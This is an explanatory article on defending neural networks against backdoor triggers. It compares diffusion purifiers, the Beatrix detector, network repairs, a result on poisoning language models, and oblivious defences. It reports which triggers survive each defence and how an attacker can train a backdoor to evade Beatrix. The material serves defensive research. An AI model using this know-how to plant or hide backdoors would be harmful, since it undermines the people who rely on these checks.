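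The first step mixes the suspicious picture $x$ with random noise $\varepsilon$, where $s$ sets how far the process goes:

$$x_s = \sqrt{1-s}\;x + \sqrt{s}\;\varepsilon$$

The network then estimates the noise in $x_s$, removes a little of it, and repeats this at lower and lower noise levels. The result should keep the original layout but have newly generated fine detail. Since the network learned from ordinary pictures, it is unlikely to regenerate a trigger that the noise has obscured.

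How much of a trigger survives depends on how much it resembles the variation found in natural pictures. A simplified denoiser shows why. Suppose that the strength of one wave varies between natural pictures with variance $V$, and that the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ relative to the picture, which is $s/(1-s)$ in the formula above. The best linear denoiser multiplies the wave's deviation from its usual strength by

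$$\frac{V}{V+\sigma^2}$$

It multiplies the trigger's contribution by the same factor, because it can't tell the two apart. Slow waves vary a great deal between photographs and fast ones vary little. With made-up but reasonable values, this share of the trigger survives:

| Type of wave | Natural spread ($\sqrt{V}$) | Noise 10 | Noise 50 | Noise 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow shading or average colour | 1,000 | 99.99% | 99.8% | 96% |
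| Medium detail | 100 | 99% | 80% | 20% |
| Fine texture | 10 | 50% | 4% | 0.2% |

Fine residuals therefore vanish at low noise levels, while a smooth ripple or a tint barely weakens. Noise strong enough to affect the ripple or tint also removes most of the medium-scale detail that identifies the object. Real diffusion models aren't linear and generate plausible detail to fill the gaps, so the percentages would differ, but the components should disappear in the same order. Because photographs come in many tints, a denoiser is also unlikely to correct one added by a trigger.

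By this reasoning, diffusion should work well against blended noise, and fairly well against ISSBA if ISSBA's changes are mostly in fine detail. Its effect on warping is harder to predict. Warped images look natural, which helps the trigger survive, but the small shifts in their outlines are fine detail that the denoiser will redraw.

### Keeping the content

Strong noise can turn one object into another, so purifiers need a way to preserve the image's content. ZIP, or zero-shot image purification, first blurs the picture and then uses a diffusion model to restore the missing detail. SampDetox adds weak noise to the whole picture, compares structures to find conspicuous triggers, and applies stronger noise where it finds them.

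*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) adds a description of the picture. An image-tagging model converts the suspicious picture into a list of words, such as "church" and "sky", and an embedding, a long list of numbers that records finer visual features. SemPurify then blurs the picture, and the image generator Stable Diffusion builds a new one from noise, guided by the blurred copy, the words and the embedding. In one example, a sticker made the classifier label a church as a dog, but none of the words related to dogs.

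However, all three guides come from the suspicious image, and the blurred copy keeps the smooth changes that make up a low-frequency or colour trigger. A strange tint could also affect the embedding.

An ablation test suggests that the guides bring back some of the trigger. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a faint cartoon elephant used as the trigger had an attack success of 84.44%. Using only the tags and the blurred copy as guides cut attack success to 0.31%, but clean accuracy was only 56.78%. Adding the embedding raised clean accuracy to 79.36% but also raised attack success to 6.11%.

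### How well the purifiers do

Yu and colleagues compared six purifiers on ResNet-34 classifiers whose training data was 5% poisoned. Three of their five triggers cover the whole picture: random noise blended in at a ratio of 0.2, a cartoon at 0.1, and a warp. BDMAE is the method from *Mask and Restore*. It looks for suspicious areas and repaints them with a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden patches from the visible ones. The table gives attack success after purification, in per cent:

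| Dataset and trigger | No defence | ShrinkPad | BDMAE | ZIP | DataElixir | SampDetox | SemPurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise | 100 | 0.6 | 30.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, cartoon | 99.6 | 1.6 | 97.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, warp | 99.8 | 13.2 | 57.3 | 9.1 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| German signs, noise | 100 | 3.6 | 17.7 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| German signs, cartoon | 99.0 | 29.3 | 98.2 | 11.6 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 5.3 |
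| German signs, warp | 99.9 | 3.0 | 14.6 | 14.5 | 56.1 | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| Imagenette, noise | 99.8 | 10.5 | 57.0 | 4.6 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 0.3 |

BDMAE is the closest of these to Februus, and it has the same weakness. It left the blended cartoon trigger almost untouched on CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs, presumably because it repainted only a small part of the trigger.

DataElixir's failures have a different cause. It purifies only the pictures it identifies as triggered, so any trigger it misses remains. SampDetox processes every picture, yet a blended-noise trigger survived almost completely on Imagenette and is still visible in the purified example that Yu and colleagues show. The weak noise that SampDetox adds first was probably not strong enough to hide the trigger. That would fit the calculation above, since even fine detail survives if the added noise is mild enough.

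The classifier can still be wrong when attack success is low, so the next table gives accuracy on clean and on triggered pictures, averaged over all five triggers, two of which are small patches. The times are for 256 × 256 pictures on an Nvidia A100 graphics card.

| Method | Clean, CIFAR-10 | Clean, signs | Clean, Imagenette | Triggered, CIFAR-10 | Triggered, signs | Triggered, Imagenette | Seconds per picture |
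|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.4% | 98.1% | 86.2% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 18.8% | – |
| ShrinkPad | 65.3% | 51.4% | 77.8% | 43.5% | 44.7% | 58.5% | 0.005 |
| BDMAE | 88.3% | 97.3% | 80.7% | 45.9% | 65.7% | 44.8% | 0.21 |
| ZIP | 75.7% | 81.3% | 81.3% | 71.7% | 75.3% | 78.8% | 1.04 |
| DataElixir | 88.6% | 94.8% | 86.3% | 68.9% | 34.3% | 55.7% | 15.29 |
| SampDetox | 78.1% | 51.9% | 85.7% | 74.5% | 47.0% | 59.1% | 12.21 |
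| SemPurify | 86.3% | 90.8% | 83.7% | 85.0% | 85.8% | 82.6% | 0.51 |

ShrinkPad stopped almost all the blended-noise attacks on CIFAR-10, but the classifier then recognised only 36.85% of those pictures. SemPurify has the best balance between stopping attacks and preserving accuracy, but it uses about 5.8 GB of graphics memory, more than three times as much as any other method here. It also lowered clean accuracy from 98.13% to 81.64% on the traffic-sign classifier with the warping backdoor, so the classifier misread nearly one clean sign in five.

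Small differences in the table mean little. Without a defence, accuracy on triggered CIFAR-10 pictures is about 10% because a tenth of them already belong to the target class. Yu and colleagues seem to have left those pictures out when scoring some of the methods. They also give two figures for SemPurify's accuracy on warped Imagenette pictures, 82.34% in the main comparison and 76.91% in the ablation test.

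The warp results need more caution because the warping grid was as large as the image, as in the tests of Cognitive Distillation. This makes the trigger closer to fine noise than to a smooth bend. Purification removes fine noise most easily, so the results provide little evidence about the original WaNet.

SemPurify also did well on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, when the trigger was an invisible perturbation. It cut attack success on a set of pet photographs from 99.30% to 3.20%, while clean accuracy fell from 96.00% to 93.40%. ShrinkPad left attack success at 47.90% on the same photographs.

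*BadToken* (2025) reports less encouraging results for ZIP on a backdoored version of the captioning model LLaVA. Trigger patterns, especially patches, could reappear after purification. This is almost the reverse of the results for Februus. A conspicuous patch has large shapes that a blur can't erase, so a defender worried about both kinds of trigger might need to combine a purifier with a method that removes regions.

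None of the triggers in the comparison by Yu and colleagues was ISSBA, a colour filter or a smooth low-frequency pattern. Combining their measurements with the earlier shrinking test and the calculations above gives this picture of what survives:

| Trigger | ShrinkPad | BDMAE | Diffusion methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | Mostly fails, but clean accuracy suffers | Often survives | Usually fails, with two exceptions on Imagenette |
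| Warp | Results vary by dataset | Often survives | Very fine warps mostly fail; smooth warps untested |
| ISSBA | Untested | Should survive | Should weaken |
| Colour filter | Survives | Should survive | Should survive |
| Smooth low-frequency | Should survive | Should survive | Should survive |

The last two rows should be tested next. A purifier that targets colour, for example by resetting the average of each colour channel, might work better against a uniform tint than any amount of added noise.

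### Looking for a mismatch inside the network

Beatrix, the detector from the paper in which SentiNet detected no ISSBA pictures, doesn't alter the picture. It relies on the fact that a triggered picture of a dog still contains a dog. If the network classifies it as a goldfish, the network's internal features will probably be an unusual combination for a goldfish, whatever the trigger looks like.

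The Gram matrix records which feature maps are active in the same places. Suppose one map has the values (1, 0, 1, 0). If a second map has the same values, their entry in the matrix is 2. If the second map is (0, 1, 0, 1) instead, the entry is 0, although the second map's average activity is unchanged. A detector that used only averages would miss the difference. Beatrix also uses higher powers of the activations, which give more weight to the strongest ones.

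To judge a new picture, Ma and colleagues take clean pictures of the predicted class and compute the median of each matrix entry and the median distance from that median. An entry counts as normal if it lies within ten median distances of the median. With a median of 50 and a median distance of 2, the normal range runs from 30 to 70. A value of 84 is 14 above the upper limit, so its deviation is 14/70, or 0.2. Beatrix averages the deviations over all entries and flags the picture if the average is higher than for, say, 95% of clean pictures.

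Using medians makes Beatrix less sensitive to a few bad reference pictures. With 30 reference pictures per class, it still identified the target class when up to five of them contained triggers. Eight pictures per class were also enough to identify the target class when all were clean. The calculation adds only about 35 microseconds per picture once the network has produced its features.

Beatrix detected 98.5% of ISSBA's triggered pictures with a precision of 99.0%, or about 10 false alarms per 1,000 clean pictures. STRIP, the blending test, detected 17.5% of the triggered pictures, and SCAn, which models the features of each class with bell curves, detected 45.8%. Ma and colleagues also trained 20 networks with ISSBA backdoors, each for a different target class. Beatrix identified the target class in 17 of them and did not flag any non-target class.

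These results, along with the high detection rates for warps and reflections, make Beatrix the best-supported alternative to SentiNet for full-image triggers. However, it needs access to the network's features, and it raises an alarm without correcting the label. Ma and colleagues didn't test colour filters or smooth low-frequency triggers. The mismatch between content and label should occur with those triggers too, unless the change in colour or shading pushes the features towards what is normal for the target class.

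### When an attacker trains against the detector

Beatrix assumes that triggered and clean pictures look different inside the network. An attacker who controls training can work against this by penalising the difference. Ma and colleagues tried it with the input-aware attack, using penalties of different strengths on the Gram matrices that Beatrix measures:

| Dataset and penalty | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Caught, 5% false alarms | Caught, 1% false alarms |
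|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, weak | 92.7% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 89.8% | 94.6% | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10, strong | 69.5% | 85.1% | 40.5% | 14.0% |
| German signs, medium | 93.8% | 95.2% | 97.4% | 93.6% |
| German signs, strong | 79.7% | 89.1% | 92.4% | 81.0% |

Ma and colleagues rightly stress that the strong penalty ruins the network's accuracy, so a buyer would probably reject the network. The medium penalty on CIFAR-10 is more worrying. The network lost about four points of clean accuracy compared with the ordinary attack, which a buyer might not notice, and Beatrix missed almost half of the triggered pictures at the stricter threshold. Beatrix did much better on the traffic signs. A detector's results on unmodified attacks are therefore a best case, and how far they fall when the attack is modified seems to depend on the dataset.

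*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a reason to think that attackers can't use poisoned labels to install a trigger rule that is too hard for any efficient method to learn. To install a backdoor this way, the attacker has to teach the network which inputs count as triggered. If the network can learn this rule from labelled examples, a defender who has as many labelled examples from the same source can run the same training procedure and obtain a copy of the rule that is about as accurate.

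Kaneko confirmed this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Attack success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret rule depended on a single position in the text, and both stayed at chance when the rule was as hard as a standard cryptographic problem. The proof does not depend on the type of network, so it should apply to image classifiers too.

The theorem is difficult to apply because it assumes a labelled sample of triggered inputs, which a defender who has never seen the attack does not have. The need for such examples fits the experience of Zeng and colleagues, whose frequency detector improved greatly once they trained it on smooth triggers. The theorem also covers only rules that reach the network through labels, so it does not apply to an attacker who edits the weights directly or manipulates the randomness of training.

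### Repairing the network

Someone who owns the network can try to remove the backdoor itself, so that neither the trigger nor its location matters any more. A comparison in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) includes four common repairs. Fine-tuning continues training on clean data. Fine-pruning first removes neurons that stay quiet on clean pictures. ANP removes neurons that react strongly to small disturbances of their weights. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a possible trigger and trains the network to ignore it. These are the attack success rates before and after:

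| Trigger | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | ANP | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker (BadNets) | 95.03% | 1.48% | 57.13% | 4.88% | 1.27% |
| Blended | 99.92% | 96.11% | 99.26% | 84.88% | 99.92% |
| WaNet | 89.73% | 17.10% | 1.09% | 2.22% | 7.53% |
| Smooth low-frequency | 99.28% | 78.44% | 98.97% | 39.99% | 1.41% |
| ISSBA | 97.86% | 74.79% | 83.50% | 60.17% | 0.58% |

All four repairs cut the warp's success rate to 17% or less, even though the warp is hard to locate. The blended trigger, the simplest of the full-image triggers, survived all four. Clean accuracy stayed above 89% in every case. Evidently, covering the whole picture does not by itself make a backdoor hard to repair. The warp may be easier to remove because it depends on precise responses to outlines, which further training or pruning disturbs. Clean pictures contain nothing like the blended pattern,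 so training on them does little to weaken the network's response to it.

Neural Cleanse gives the most extreme results. On the blended trigger, the network's clean accuracy and attack success were exactly the same before and after the repair, so Neural Cleanse probably found no backdoor and left the network alone. It almost eliminated the ISSBA and low-frequency backdoors, although it searches for a small pattern and neither trigger is one. Ya and colleagues found that other patterns can set off the same backdoor, which may explain this success. Training the network to ignore a substitute pattern can be enough to disable the real trigger.

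The repair's success on WaNet also conflicts with Nguyen and Tran's claim that Neural Cleanse doesn't flag their networks. The two tests may have used different training settings, and Neural Cleanse flags networks based on a threshold, so a borderline network could be flagged in one test and not in the other. The repair either works very well or does nothing, so a defender can't count on it.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

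All of these methods are supported by measurements, but none comes with a guarantee. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) ask whether a defender can prove that a backdoor is gone. This is difficult because Goldwasser and others had earlier shown that an attacker can sometimes plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect without breaking standard cryptography. The 2024 approach aims to remove a backdoor whether or not it can be detected, which the paper's authors compare to washing one's hands to remove germs.

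The idea comes from a method for correcting a faulty program without finding out which inputs it gets wrong. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but is wrong for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute 37 + 85 reliably, we can pick a random number such as 20 and use the program to compute 37 + 20 and 85 − 20. The results should be 57 and 65, and adding these with the same program should give 22, which is correct modulo 100. All three results are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common final result makes an error very unlikely.

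A defender could treat a backdoored network as one that is right about most pictures and wrong about those with the trigger, and so should never run it directly on the suspicious picture. Randomized smoothing, which adds noise to a picture many times and takes a vote on the results, doesn't stop backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can corrupt every point in the neighbourhood of the chosen picture, which makes the vote wrong too. Purification has a similar weakness, since the purified picture is still very similar to the suspicious one.

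Asking about unrelated inputs works only if the correct answers are related in a known way. For addition, the relation is simple arithmetic. Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for three other cases.

The first method covers "Fourier-heavy" functions, which take yes-or-no inputs and have labels that are nearly a sum of a few strong terms, each a product of some of the inputs. The "frequencies" are these products and are unrelated to spatial frequencies in an image. Shallow decision trees are an example of such functions. An accurate network must contain the same strong terms, however the attacker has altered it on rare inputs. The defender queries the network to identify these terms, then estimates their sizes from fresh, trusted data. The resulting model is practically independent of the attacker's choices. In some cases this takes much less work than learning from scratch.

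In the second case, the labels are numbers that follow a nearly linear function. To label a suspicious point $x^*$, the defender picks two random points on a line through it, at distances $r$ and $r'$ in the same direction, and asks the network $f$ about both. Extending the line back gives

$$y^* = \frac{r' f(x) - r f(x')}{r' - r}$$

If the points are at distances 4 and 5 from $x^*$ and the network outputs 14 and 16, the label at $x^*$ is 5 × 14 − 4 × 16 = 6. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median. The difficult step is choosing the points so that each, on its own, is uniformly distributed over all possible inputs. The attacker then can't make the network wrong at these points more often than it is on average.

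The third case extends this to polynomials. A polynomial of degree $d$ needs $d+1$ points on each line.

The guarantee is that the corrected answer will be nearly the same as a clean model's, whatever the attacker did, if two conditions hold. The supplied network must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a small test set, and the true labels must follow one of these simple forms, which the defender generally has to assume. For a triggered picture, this would be enough to cancel the trigger's effect, although the clean model might still be wrong about the picture for reasons unrelated to the trigger.

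The extrapolation also magnifies small errors. In the example above, an error of 0.1 in each answer could shift the result by 0.9. The magnification grows with the number of inputs, because in many dimensions almost all random points are far from $x^*$. The basic linear result requires the network's answers to be $20n$ times as precise as the final label, where $n$ is the number of inputs. A 32 × 32 colour picture has 3,072 inputs, so the factor is 61,440. An improved version reduces the growth if the noise in the true labels is harmless. For polynomials, the factor is of the order of $(nd^2)^d$, where $d$ is the degree, or about 151 million for a quadratic function of the same picture, before constants. Goldwasser and colleagues show that roughly this kind of growth is unavoidable in a closely related version of the problem.

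The proofs for linear and polynomial functions make assumptions that don't hold for image classifiers, and this is a bigger obstacle than precision. Whether a picture shows a dog is not close to a linear function of its pixels, or to any low-degree polynomial. The proofs also assume that inputs are spread evenly over a set and that the set is convex, meaning it contains every point between any two of its members. Photographs meet neither condition. Random pixel values look like static, and the point halfway between a photograph of a dog and one of a bridge is a double exposure. A classifier's accuracy on real photographs is no evidence of its accuracy on such inputs, so the defender has no trustworthy points to work back from.

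Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether common kinds of real data have another relation between labels that a defender could use. They also suggest using the network's weights, since their current methods only query the network.
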